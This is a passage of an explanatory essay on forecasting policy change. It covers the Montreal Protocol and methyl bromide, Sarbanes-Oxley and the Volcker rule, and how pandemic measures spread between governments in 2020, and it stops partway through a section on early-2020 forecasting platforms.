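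In May the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out skeptical, sent the White House a cost-benefit analysis. It estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits around 100 times the costs. The further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, only about 7% of the total, but the economists concluded that it was probably worth the cost as well. The analysis took a powerful argument away from Hodel's side, which had expected economics to support it.

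A cabinet-level meeting on May 20 failed to reach agreement. Secretary of State George Shultz then wrote to Attorney General Edwin Meese, who chaired the group, that backsliding could reopen the whole negotiation. Shultz also warned that if the treaty failed, the United States could end up with controls while other countries had none. This second warning was probably the best argument for a conservative audience, since the courts were likely to force the EPA to act anyway. Meese, who seems to have sympathized with Hodel, answered that every cabinet member should have a say.

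Meanwhile, the press learned that treaty opponents had suggested people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists and journalists ridiculed the idea. On the morning of June 18, before a meeting on the treaty, Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By June 24 he had initialed every option that the State Department and the EPA both supported, including the second step.

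Nobody has fully explained what happened in those six days. Benedick told the Senate in 2005 that the ridicule had eventually led to Reagan's decision, but elsewhere he credited Shultz's private intervention, according to the National Security Archive. The archive believes the economists' analysis must also have mattered, and notes that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the administration's conservatives. The White House deliberately kept the decision quiet. An outside forecaster could see that industry had stayed out of Hodel's campaign and that the press was mocking it, but could not have known in early July that the president had settled the question.

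### Science, profit or diplomacy

Participants in the negotiations explain the treaty differently, often in ways that flatter their own profession. Diplomats praised a new era of environmental statesmanship, and the companies said they had followed the science. But Benedick, a diplomat himself, gives most of the credit to scientists. Each explanation suggests different signs for forecasters to watch.

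| Explanation | What to watch | What it showed at the end of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Estimates of future ozone loss, measurements over populated areas, evidence of the cause | A frightening hole with no proven cause, and no clear loss elsewhere |
| Commercial interest | Profit margins, progress on substitutes, splits between companies | Weak margins, known substitutes, and American companies in favor of limits |
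| Diplomacy | Deadlines, negotiating mandates, what happens if talks fail | A 1987 target, an American proposal for deep cuts, and European opposition |

Science was the reason anyone was negotiating, and it informed DuPont's internal review and the economists' estimates of lives saved. But the proof came too late to explain the treaty. Scientists were flying instruments through the Antarctic stratosphere while the diplomats finished their work in Montreal, and they announced their first results about two weeks after the signing. A forecaster who expected governments to wait for proof would have failed to predict the treaty, but would have done well at predicting the stricter rules that followed.

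Commercial interest explains why the strongest potential opponent in Washington stayed quiet in the spring of 1987. It also produced the most useful public sign of the coming shift, the alliance's change of position, which came three months before formal talks began and a year before the signing. But it can't explain the size of the cuts, because DuPont wanted a cap and the treaty halved production.

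Diplomacy and internal politics are a more convincing explanation for that. American negotiators asked for far more than a freeze, kept the 50% cut in the negotiations despite opposition at home and abroad, and could credibly threaten unilateral rules. They were also working towards a 1987 target, a scheduled policy window that anyone could have known about in March 1985.

Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political will, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary for the Montreal Protocol. That may well be true, but one treaty can't prove it, because there is no comparable negotiation in which one of the three was missing. By the end of 1986, the public evidence probably justified better than even odds of some binding limit within a year, and much lower odds of a 50% cut.

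### Methyl bromide: the same treaty without an eager producer

Methyl bromide is the closest thing to a test of the industry explanation. Farmers inject this gas into the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, to kill worms, weeds and fungi. It releases bromine, which destroys far more ozone, atom for atom, than chlorine does. If commercial interest mattered as much as Maxwell and Briscoe think, methyl bromide should have been harder to control than CFCs, because its producers had no profitable replacement to sell.

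Governments found methyl bromide harder to restrict than CFCs. It was produced by a handful of bromine companies, mainly in the United States and Israel, and the alternatives were mostly other companies' pesticides or changes in farming methods. None worked as well on every crop. Switching was also expensive for a small number of growers, who had good reason to lobby, whereas the cost of replacing CFCs was spread over millions of refrigerators and cars.

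The parties to the treaty added methyl bromide in 1992, but at first agreed only to freeze its use at 1991 levels from 1995. American law required production to end in 2001, but in 1998 Congress delayed this to 2005, the date that governments had by then set for industrialized countries. Growers without a workable alternative could still apply for "critical use" exemptions. For 2005 the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, and California's strawberry growers kept using the gas until 2016. Treatments to keep pests out of traded goods remain exempt.

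So the industry explanation predicts the delays and exemptions fairly well, but it does worse at predicting whether controls would come at all. Governments agreed to a phase-out even though no large producer broke ranks, and industrialized countries have ended nearly all the uses it covered. Adding a chemical to an existing treaty is much easier than negotiating a new treaty. By November 2026, so little was left to review that the parties had their methyl bromide experts report only once every two years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

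The comparison has other weaknesses. Scientists were less sure how much of the methyl bromide in the air came from people, since the oceans and burning vegetation also release it. Nothing like the ozone hole made the gas famous, either. Some of the difference in treatment might therefore have nothing to do with the producers.

### How the treaty tightened

The scientific findings of 1987 and 1988 made the original targets look inadequate, because the Antarctic hole would be permanent even if atmospheric chlorine stopped rising. Developing countries had used less than a fifth of the world's CFCs and didn't see why they should pay for the damage. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early in the talks, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." In June 1990, governments meeting in London agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and to create a fund to help developing countries.

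By 1991 DuPont executives were urging the EPA to bring the American deadline forward, and President George H. W. Bush then moved it to the end of 1995. But the company could not control how far the rules went. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers made as CFCs became scarce. It also limited HCFCs, substitutes that still did some damage to ozone, although DuPont had testified that industry needed them. Electronics companies, which had been among DuPont's most profitable customers, didn't wait for a substitute. They learned to clean circuit boards with water or not to clean them at all, and AT&T used a solvent derived from citrus fruit.

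The switch cost much less than companies had predicted. Governments extended the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90. In 2016, in Kigali, they agreed to cut back HFCs, which replaced CFCs in many uses and don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In November 2026 they approved a $695 million budget for the fund over the next three years, and the Ozone Secretariat said countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

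The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* takes these projections from the 2022 scientific assessment, the most recent full one. The next is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

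The ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that measures the hole with NASA, attributed its size in 2026 to unusual weather and still expects recovery later this century. NASA's former ozone chief, Paul Newman, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

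An old exemption may be a more lasting problem. The treaty doesn't restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Together, the emissions and debris from spacecraft could delay recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

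## Public anger and lobbying power: financial rules after 2001 and 2008

In 2002 Congress passed strict accounting rules five weeks after a scandal, although accountants had defeated some of the same rules in 2000. In 2010 it barred the big American banks from trading for their own profit, even though none of them had broken with the rest of the industry as DuPont had. Both industries had money, expert lobbyists and allies in each party, and they usually got their way in Congress except when voters were angry and paying attention.

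### Why business usually wins

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2010) studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands and concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Salience is how much attention the public and the press give an issue.

On subjects that don't interest the public, ministers rely on companies for expertise and often let managers sit on the committees that draft the rules. Ministers can side with business without political harm because hardly any voters will hear of it, but they may lose votes for it once the subject is on the evening news. Politicians can't observe voters' attention directly, so they tend to judge it from press coverage.

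A study by Alexander Dyck and colleagues, which Good Authority describes, tested this on the Seventeenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which let voters elect senators directly. Big business had reason to dislike the amendment. It failed in the Senate in 1902 and passed in 1911. Between those votes, *Cosmopolitan*, then a magazine that exposed corruption, ran a series called "The Treason of the Senate". A one-standard-deviation increase in the magazine's circulation made a senator 31 percentage points more likely to switch from no to yes. Some of that effect may be because people who bought such a magazine probably favored reform already.

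Researchers usually measure salience with counts of news stories, hearings or polls. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) gives figures for all three from the months before the accounting law passed in July 2002.

| Measure | Reading | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| News counts | 471 stories about business scandals on the main networks' evening news in January–July 2002, up from 52 a year earlier | Counts the stories but not which side they help |
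| Hearings | 17 hearings by the two committees that wrote the bills, from December 2001 to April 2002 | Committees may finish long before a vote |
| Polls | 20% of Americans confident in big business in June 2002, down from 28% a year earlier | Measures what people think of business, not how closely they are following it |

A forecaster who tracked only the hearings would have thought in June 2002 that the issue was fading. The confidence poll would have been no better as a warning. It stood at 21% in March 1995, and that year Congress made it harder for shareholders to sue companies for fraud, overriding President Clinton's veto.

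News counts worked better in 2002. The coverage clearly favored stricter rules, since more than 80% of the scandal stories presented the problem as one for the government to fix. The same number of stories might have helped business if they had focused on the cost of new rules.

### Sarbanes-Oxley

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron. In April 2002 the Republican-controlled House passed a mild bill by 334 votes to 90, with the accounting profession's support. Many Democrats thought it too weak but voted for it because a vote against it would have been hard to explain to voters.

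In the Senate, Paul Sarbanes, the Democrat who chaired the Banking Committee, wanted to create a powerful new regulator for auditors and to ban them from selling most other services to the companies they audited. Republicans on the committee submitted more than a hundred amendments. On June 10 *The New York Times* reported that the bill's opponents thought the political pressure from Enron's collapse had faded, and the majority leader, Tom Daschle, hoped at best for a vote after the August recess. Sarbanes then won over Michael Enzi, the only accountant in the Senate, by allowing up to two accountants on the new regulator's board. On June 18 the committee approved the bill 17 to 4, with six of its ten Republicans in favor.

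A week later, on June 25, the telecommunications company WorldCom disclosed that it had hidden $3.8 billion of expenses. Daschle now predicted 80 votes for the bill. It passed the Senate by 97 to 0 on July 15. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on July 21. House and Senate negotiators adopted the Senate's bill almost unchanged, and on July 25 the Senate passed the final version by 99 to 0 and the House by 423 to 3. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30, 35 days after WorldCom's disclosure.

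The SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform* argues that Enron alone would have produced only a modest law, probably based on the House bill. That may be right, but the committee vote of June 18 suggests that a stricter bill was already gaining support before WorldCom's accounting problems became public. The most pessimistic reporting came out before that vote. On June 24, a careful forecaster could have thought that some accounting law was very likely to pass by the end of the year, that a strict one had perhaps an even chance of passing by then, and that a strict one had almost no chance of passing by the end of July.

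Another scandal was also much more likely than another nuclear accident. Accounting frauds tend to come to light around the same time, because falling share prices expose them and nervous auditors check accounts more closely. By June 2002 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had been falling for months.

Two other signs were publicly visible. Congressional elections were due in November, and Republicans feared that Democrats would call them soft on corporate crime. Business groups were also divided over the Senate bill. The Business Roundtable, which represents large corporations, supported it, while the Chamber of Commerce, whose members are mostly small firms, opposed it. Large companies could more easily afford to comply, and may also have wanted to distance themselves from WorldCom.

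### Old proposals, new law

Romano traced four of the law's main requirements to their sources. Most had been around for some time.

| Requirement | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Auditors may not sell most other services to the companies they audit | A proposal that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, had failed to get through in full in 2000 |
| Only independent directors may sit on the committee that oversees the audit | Stock exchange rules that allowed exceptions, which a former SEC official urged Congress to remove |
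| Executives must certify the accounts | The House Democrats' bill, after a House committee had rejected the idea by one vote in April |
| Companies may not lend money to their executives | A disclosure rule in both bills, which the Senate turned into a ban after a speech by Bush |

Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC until early 2001, led the fight of 2000 and lost because both parties in Congress sided with the accountants. Two years later, he and the SEC's former chief accountant, Lynn Turner, were the Democrats' most trusted advisers. A forecaster could have predicted much of the law's content from Levitt's old proposals, but not the loan ban. Sarbanes's committee had declined to go that far. The Senate added the ban without debate on July 12, three days after Bush asked companies to stop such loans.

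Hardly anyone outside the committees followed the details. Of the 53 senators who spoke on the bill, only eight mentioned audit committees. Public anger forced Congress to pass a bill, but a few specialists decided what it required, much as they would have on an issue the public ignored. Romano thinks they chose badly, since most of the research available in 2002 suggested that these requirements would do little for investors. Legislators either didn't know of that research or ignored it.

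### Reading expectations from share prices

Share prices offer a record of what investors expected that hindsight can't distort. In an event study, researchers pick the days when news about a bill came out and compare how share prices moved with how they would probably have moved otherwise:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The expected return usually comes from the rest of the market. If the news was only about the bill's chances, then:

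abnormal return = change in the law's probability × the law's effect on the company's value

If a law would cut a company's value by 4%, and a committee vote raises its probability from 30% to 80%, the shares should fall by 0.5 × 4%, or 2%. If investors already thought the law 95% likely, its enactment would lower the price by only 0.2%. A small reaction can therefore mean either that the law would do the company little harm or that investors expected it. The 2% fall could also come from a 25-point rise in the probability of a law that would cut the company's value by 8%.

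Three event studies produced conflicting results on whether investors welcomed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *Economic Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Zhang, 2007) found that American companies lost value around the key dates. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and Capital-Market Behavior* (Jain and Rezaee, 2006) found that share prices rose on news that made the law more likely and fell on news that made it less likely. *Market Reaction to Events Surrounding the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and Earnings Management* (Li, Pincus and Rego, 2008) also found gains.

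The law covered nearly every company listed in the United States, so there was no obvious group of unaffected American companies for comparison. Zhang instead compared American companies with foreign ones whose shares didn't trade in the United States. But the scandals were American, so American shares might have done worse that summer even without a new law.

The choice of dates matters even more. Share prices fell steeply until July 23, then the S&P 500 jumped by almost 6% on July 24, the day negotiators agreed on the final text. A study that gives more weight to mid-July will tend to find that the law hurt companies, while one that gives more weight to the agreement will tend to find that it helped them. Investors may have welcomed the law or, as Senator Phil Gramm suggested, been relieved that it wasn't harsher. Romano doubts both explanations, since the index was back near its July level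 by October.

Comparing companies doesn't settle the question either. Jain and Rezaee found larger gains at companies that were already well run and reliably audited, whereas Li and colleagues found larger gains at companies that had manipulated their reported profits more.

The studies are also weak evidence of when investors began to expect the law, because researchers chose the dates after they knew which events had led to it. Romano reviewed the event studies available by 2005 and found mostly insignificant results. The exception was a fall in share prices around WorldCom's bankruptcy, but the Senate had already passed the bill 97 to 0, so people could forecast the law without looking at share prices. There is no clear evidence that investors expected a strict law before WorldCom's disclosure.

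### The Volcker rule

An event study works better when a rule would hit a few companies much harder than the rest, as the Volcker rule did. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, wanted to stop banks from betting their own money on the markets, known as proprietary trading, because the government insures bank deposits and taxpayers may have to cover the losses. The rule restricts this trading and limits banks' investments in hedge funds and private equity funds.

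In *The Volcker Rule*, Krawiec and Liu trace the proposal to a January 2009 report from the Group of Thirty, a body of senior bankers and economists. Neither Congress nor the new Obama administration took it up. The Treasury's 89-page plan for financial reform, published that June, had one sentence on proprietary trading. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner and the president's chief economic adviser, Larry Summers, resisted the idea because they believed closer supervision of the largest firms would be enough.

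On January 21, 2010, President Obama endorsed the Volcker Rule. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America shares each lost more than 6% that day, while the S&P 500 fell by about 2%. Investors evidently had not expected the announcement, even though they had a lot of money at stake. Six months later the rule became law as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the largest overhaul of American financial regulation since the 1930s.

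### What was visible in December 2009

A forecaster in December 2009 had good reasons to dismiss the rule's chances. The two officials most responsible for economic policy opposed it, and the House had just passed its reform bill without an outright ban.

But the proposal had been public for almost a year, and Volcker was an adviser to the president. Supporters could also attach the ban to the House bill, which was already moving through Congress. In mid-December, Senators Maria Cantwell and John McCain introduced a much stricter bill that would have separated ordinary banking from investment banking altogether.

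Anger at the banks was easy to see. Unemployment reached 10.1% in October 2009, the same month that Goldman Sachs led other investment banks in announcing large bonuses. Woolley and Ziegler (2011), in *The Two-Tiered Politics of Financial Reform in the United States*, report that private White House polling in the following weeks showed that the public thought Obama was too close to Wall Street. On December 13, Obama complained on television about "fat-cat bankers" who were fighting reform after taxpayers had rescued them.

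So the rule's chances depended heavily on whether the president, who was under growing pressure to look tougher, would overrule two advisers. A forecaster could have estimated the chance of any major reform law by the end of 2010, then the chance that such a law would include a trading ban. Suppose these were 65% and 8%. The ban's overall chance was then about 5%. A forecaster who took the president's anger seriously might have doubled the 8%, which would still have left the ban unlikely.

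In January the two parts of the forecast moved in opposite directions. On January 19 the Republican Scott Brown won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which left the Democrats one vote short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by refusing to end debate. Obama endorsed the ban two days later. If Brown's victory cut the chance of a reform law to 55%, and the endorsement raised the chance that it would include the ban to 60%, the ban's overall chance rose to 33%. The forecast should have risen more that week than in any other, but someone who watched only the Senate vote count would have lowered it.

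### The Goldman Sachs hearing

By April 2010, nineteen months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, Republicans were filibustering the bill. On April 27 Senator Carl Levin questioned Goldman Sachs executives in a hearing that lasted roughly 11 hours. His subcommittee had obtained about two million of the bank's emails, including some in which employees disparaged investments that the bank was selling to its clients. Asked how it felt to read them, the chief financial officer said it was unfortunate to have that on email.

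The Republicans gave up the filibuster the next day. In a book reviewed in Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), Culpepper and the political scientist Taeku Lee argue that opposing the bill had become too embarrassing, though nobody in Congress had changed their mind about it. Bean (2016), who worked on Levin's investigation, also recalls that the hearings helped break the filibuster.

The hearing was probably one of several things that helped the bill. The SEC had charged Goldman Sachs with fraud eleven days earlier, which Woolley and Ziegler describe as a major boost for reform. The two parties had also been negotiating over the bill for weeks. The hearing can't explain why the bill included the Volcker rule, since Obama had endorsed the rule three months before the hearing.

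In a 2016 online experiment for *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, Culpepper and Lee tested how such coverage affects opinion. One group read about Goldman's chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, and the bank's deal-making, another read about Goldman and rules on conflicts of interest, and a control group read neither. Compared with the control group, people who read about Blankfein felt more hostile, wanted more regulation and blamed banks more for the crisis.

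In a larger experiment, reported in *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee surveyed 27,673 people in six countries in early 2020. They showed about 17,500 of them a news article about either a real bank scandal or, for the control group, an ordinary company such as the retailer Office Depot. Respondents then rated six statements, for example that bankers who take reckless risks should face jail. Scandal articles raised support for regulation by 13% to 17% of a standard deviation. On a question that splits the public evenly, a change of that size would raise support from 50% to about 56%.

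The effect was clear in Australia, France, Germany and the United States, but too small to be sure of in Britain and Switzerland. An upbeat article about a bank made no significant difference, and stories about individual victims worked no better than plain accounts of what the bank had done.

A six-point effect from a single article is respectable, but it can't fully explain why a filibuster collapsed. A scandal probably matters more by drawing attention to an issue people already have opinions about, and by making politicians expect that attention, than by changing those opinions. The experiments measured opinions rather than attention, so they support only part of Culpepper's theory.

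Dodd-Frank also fits the theory poorly because its salience was only moderate. Woolley and Ziegler report that the public searched for news about financial reform much less than for news about health care reform. The largest financial firms blocked many of the measures they disliked most, and the Senate soundly rejected a proposal to break up the biggest banks. To win Senator Scott Brown's support, negotiators let banks keep investing up to 3% of their core capital in hedge funds and private equity funds. The final bill passed the Senate with no votes to spare, while a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions died in the same Congress.

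Scandals may have become less effective since then. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper warns that public attention can restrain business only when people get the same news. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, 31% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation, and Congress passed no strict rules in response. The reviewer in *Prospect* points out that the book's best examples of scandals that led to reform are all at least ten years old. A forecaster should therefore check whether supporters of both parties blame the same thing before treating a scandal as a sign that new rules are coming.

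### After the signing

Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on loans to executives took effect the day Bush signed the act. The Volcker rule took much longer because Dodd-Frank left regulators to define the rule's most important terms. The law banned proprietary trading, in which a bank trades for its own profit, but allowed market making, in which a bank buys shares to sell to customers. Regulators had to work out how to tell the two apart, because a bank that makes markets also holds shares for a while and may profit if the price rises.

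Krawiec and Liu counted nearly 450 meetings about the rule between federal agencies and outsiders in the fifteen months after the law passed. The vast majority were with financial firms or their representatives, and JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley accounted for more than 15%. Five agencies adopted the final version in December 2013, with exemptions for market making, underwriting, hedging and many other activities. Banks had until July 2015 to comply, and until 2017 for some older fund investments. Volcker wondered whether the banks had concluded that they could keep lobbying indefinitely.

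The law soon led several large banks to close their separate proprietary trading desks, even before it was binding. This was a fairly small concession, because the desks brought in only a small part of the banks' revenue. A forecaster who said in July 2010 that the ban would be in force by the end of 2013 would still have been wrong. The delay was partly foreseeable from the number of terms the law left for regulators to define.

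Attention fell after the law passed, and Culpepper's theory predicts that lobbyists would then regain some influence. *Fifty Shades of Green* (Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen, 2017) studied House votes from 2013 to 2015 on measures to weaken Dodd-Frank. Each $100,000 that a Democrat received from the financial industry raised the odds of switching to the industry's side by 13.9%. For a member with a 20% chance of switching, $300,000 would raise that chance to about 27%. Donors also give to politicians who already agree with them, which could account for some of the link. *How Much Can the U.S. Congress Resist Political Money* (2020), by the same researchers, concentrated on representatives who had originally voted for the law, so dislike of the whole reform is unlikely to explain their later votes.

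In 2018 Congress exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets from the Volcker rule. In 2019 and 2020 regulators simplified the rule's tests for forbidden trading and let banks invest in more kinds of funds. The 2018 law also raised the size at which banks automatically faced stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion, failed in 2023. People disagree about whether the old rules would have saved it.

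Dodd-Frank had also created a consumer protection bureau and funded it from the Federal Reserve's budget, so that Congress couldn't withhold its money in the yearly spending bills. In 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. Culpepper told Grossmann (2026), in an interview for *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, that rules passed after a scandal usually go a little too far and that business then gradually weakens them.

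Congress had repealed neither law by 2026. The Volcker rule, though looser, still bars large banks from proprietary trading. Sarbanes-Oxley has been weakened less, mainly for small and newly listed companies. Dodd-Frank permanently excused the smallest listed companies from having an auditor check their internal financial controls, and a 2012 law excused many newly listed ones for up to five years. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the accounting regulator Sarbanes had fought for, but senators dropped the provision because it broke the Senate's rules for budget bills.

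## Governments copying one another: pandemic measures and age limits on social media

Congress passed both financial laws in response to American failures, but governments also respond to one another. Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy from one government to others through copying, learning or pressure. In March 2020, most rich countries closed their schools within about two weeks of one another. Since 2024, a few countries have followed Australia in setting a minimum age for social media accounts. If governments follow one another, a forecaster can treat each adoption as evidence that others are more likely.

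### Why one government follows another

A government may follow another for several reasons, which imply different orders and speeds of adoption.

| Route | Why a government follows | Who tends to follow first | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | The policy worked elsewhere | Governments with the same problem | Slowly, because results take time |
| Copying | Adopting looks responsible, or refusing looks negligent | Neighbors, and countries that compare themselves with the adopter | Quickly, often before there are any results |
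| Competition | Rivals' rules affect its own companies | Trading rivals | In a bunch, after a long wait |
| Pressure | A stronger government or a bloc insists | Members and dependents | By a set deadline |

Competition usually discourages strict controls, because the first country to adopt one may put its own companies at a disadvantage, as the United States did when it banned CFC sprays.

Adoption dates can help to separate learning from copying. A government that adopts a rule before anyone has measured its effects can't have learned that the rule works, but it may have learned something else, such as whether voters will put up with it.

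Governments can also act at the same time without influencing one another, just as people on a street all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. This explanation is especially hard to rule out in a pandemic.

### What the plans advised before 2020

*The untold story of the birth of social distancing* (Lipton and Steinhauer, 2020) reports that in 2006 many American officials thought closing schools and keeping people at home during a pandemic was politically infeasible. President George W. Bush had asked for a better pandemic plan after reading John Barry's history of the 1918 influenza. Two government doctors, Richard Hatchett and Carter Mecher, proposed closures and distancing to slow the disease until a vaccine was ready. They drew on a model that began as a 14-year-old's school project. In its simulated town of 10,000 people, closing the schools cut the number who fell ill from about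 5,000 to 500.

Other evidence came from the 1918 influenza pandemic. Philadelphia went ahead with a parade that drew hundreds of thousands of people, while St. Louis quickly closed its schools, theaters and churches and had far fewer deaths. Two studies, one of 43 American cities and the other of 17, concluded that cities did better if they acted early and combined several measures. A third study estimated that deaths fell by 10% to 30%, according to *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics*.

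Barry disputed some of this evidence in *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago*. The 43-city study counted Chicago among the earliest to act, but the city's health department recorded only two actions on the date in question: a state ban on public funerals and an order for teachers to inspect schoolchildren. Its most substantial measure came three weeks later, when deaths peaked.

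D. A. Henderson, who had led the eradication of smallpox, objected that teenagers would meet at the mall, poor children would miss their school lunches, and nurses would have to stay home with their families. The administration sided with Hatchett and Mecher anyway. In February 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published their approach as *Interim Pre-pandemic Planning Guidance*.

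The World Health Organization (WHO) was more cautious. It published *Non-pharmaceutical public health measures for mitigating the risk and impact* in October 2019, weeks before the first known COVID-19 cases. The report made 18 recommendations for influenza and rated the evidence for most of the measures as very low quality.

| Measure | US guidance, 2007 | WHO guidance, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing schools | For up to 12 weeks in the worst pandemics | An option in severe pandemics |
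| Canceling large gatherings | Yes, in severe pandemics | Avoid crowding in moderate and severe pandemics |
| Quarantining exposed people | Voluntary, for a patient's household | Not recommended |
| Closing workplaces | No, but change schedules and layouts | A last step in extraordinarily severe pandemics |
| Closing borders | Not covered | Not recommended, with narrow exceptions |
| Ordering everyone to stay at home | Not included | Not included |

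School closures were official American policy 13 years before governors ordered them. The CDC's 2007 guidance sorted pandemics into five categories by the share of patients who died, and the top category began at 2%. In February 2020, Chinese scientists reported that 2.3% of patients with confirmed infections had died. The CDC had replaced the five categories by then, but a forecaster who knew the old plan and took that figure at face value had good reason to expect schools to close if the virus spread in the United States.

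General stay-at-home orders and border closures were much harder to predict from the plans. The political scientists Macedo and Lee, replying to critics in *Boston Review*, emphasize that the plans also warned of very high costs. People facing a different virus don't have to follow plans written for influenza, but those plans show which measures specialists had already accepted.

### From Wuhan to Florida

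On January 23, 2020, China sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. WHO's representative in China called this unprecedented in public health history and said WHO had not recommended it. WHO declared an international emergency on January 30, and the United States restricted travel from China the next day. There were then about 10,000 confirmed cases worldwide, according to Windows on Theory's *experts shmexperts* (2020). At the start of March, WHO (2020) was still advising against travel or trade restrictions on affected countries.

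Italy sealed off 11 northern towns, with about 50,000 residents, on February 23. It closed schools nationwide on March 5, locked down Lombardy and neighboring provinces on March 8, and extended the lockdown to the whole country on March 10. Denmark announced school closures the following day. Spain locked down on March 14, France on March 17 and Britain on March 23.

Italy's decision to lock down changed opinions about what was politically possible. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London whose team's projections influenced British policy, told *The Times* nine months later, in December, that scientists had assumed a European government could not get away with a Chinese-style lockdown until Italy did. His recollection should be treated with some caution, but the order of events supports it. Hardly any European government considered a national lockdown in the six weeks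 after Wuhan's, but several imposed one in the two weeks after Italy's.

Governments learned about compliance this way, but nobody yet knew how well the measures worked. As late as April 2, Imai, Gaythorpe and colleagues (2020) noted in *Adoption and impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19* that researchers had done comparatively little work on how the measures affected the new disease.

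### Copying or a common threat

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2020) is the best-known test of whether governments copied one another's pandemic measures. It covers 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from January 15 to March 30, 2020. The researchers recorded when each government introduced five nationwide measures: school closures, workplace closures, cancellations of public events, restrictions on movement within the country, and public information campaigns. Four of the five spread to about 80% of the countries within two weeks in March.

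The researchers then used a Cox model, which estimates how different factors raise or lower the rate at which something happens. The model gives each factor a hazard ratio. A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the daily rate of adoption. Each earlier adoption of a measure in the same region had a hazard ratio of 1.32 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.54).

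Small increases like this compound. Suppose a government has a 2% chance of closing its schools on any given day when none of its neighbors has done so. If each neighbor's closure multiplies that chance by 1.32, then:

daily chance = 2% × 1.32ⁿ

where n is the number of neighbors that have already closed theirs.

| Neighbors that have closed schools | Chance on a given day | Chance within a week |
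|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 13% |
| 5 | 8% | 44% |
| 10 | 32% | 93% |

A forecaster who stuck to the 13% while ten neighboring countries closed their schools would have been badly wrong, even if nothing had changed within the country.

Deaths within a country poorly predicted how soon its government acted. Readiness made some difference, with each extra hospital bed per 1,000 people associated with a 30% lower rate of adoption. Densely populated countries moved faster. More democratic countries were slower to act but responded more to their neighbors.

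Sebhatu and colleagues recognize that a shared threat could also produce simultaneous closures. They therefore counted adoptions in each country's region, because they expected governments to pay most attention to their neighbors. The effect was weaker when they counted adoptions across the whole OECD. Accounting for WHO's declaration of a pandemic on March 11 didn't change the main results.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because outbreaks also spread between neighboring countries. An Austrian minister in early March had good reason to worry about infections in Lombardy, regardless of how the Italian government responded. The model included deaths in each country but not in its neighbors. Deaths also lag infections by several weeks, so a low count in mid-March was weak evidence that a country had no need to act. The figure of 1.32 probably overstates how much governments copied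 one another. It could still be useful for forecasting, since a closure in one country helps predict closures in its neighbors whether it causes them or just reflects the same danger.

Sweden kept its primary schools open while Denmark and Norway closed theirs, so even close neighbors don't always copy one another. *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes* found that New York, California, Texas and Florida eventually adopted very similar measures, but at different times. California told residents to stay at home on March 19, while Florida waited until early April. Christopher Adolph and colleagues reported in 2021 that Republican governors were slower to adopt distancing measures, other things being equal. Copying seems to predict which measures a government will adopt more reliably than the exact date, which also depends on who is in charge.

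### What forecasters expected in early 2020

Few people were publicly forecasting closures before they happened. While the virus still had its provisional name, *Attempted summary of the 2019-nCoV situation* listed the public platforms with forecasting questions about it. One had about 20 questions but few predictions, Metaculus had a handful, and a Johns Hopkins project had three.

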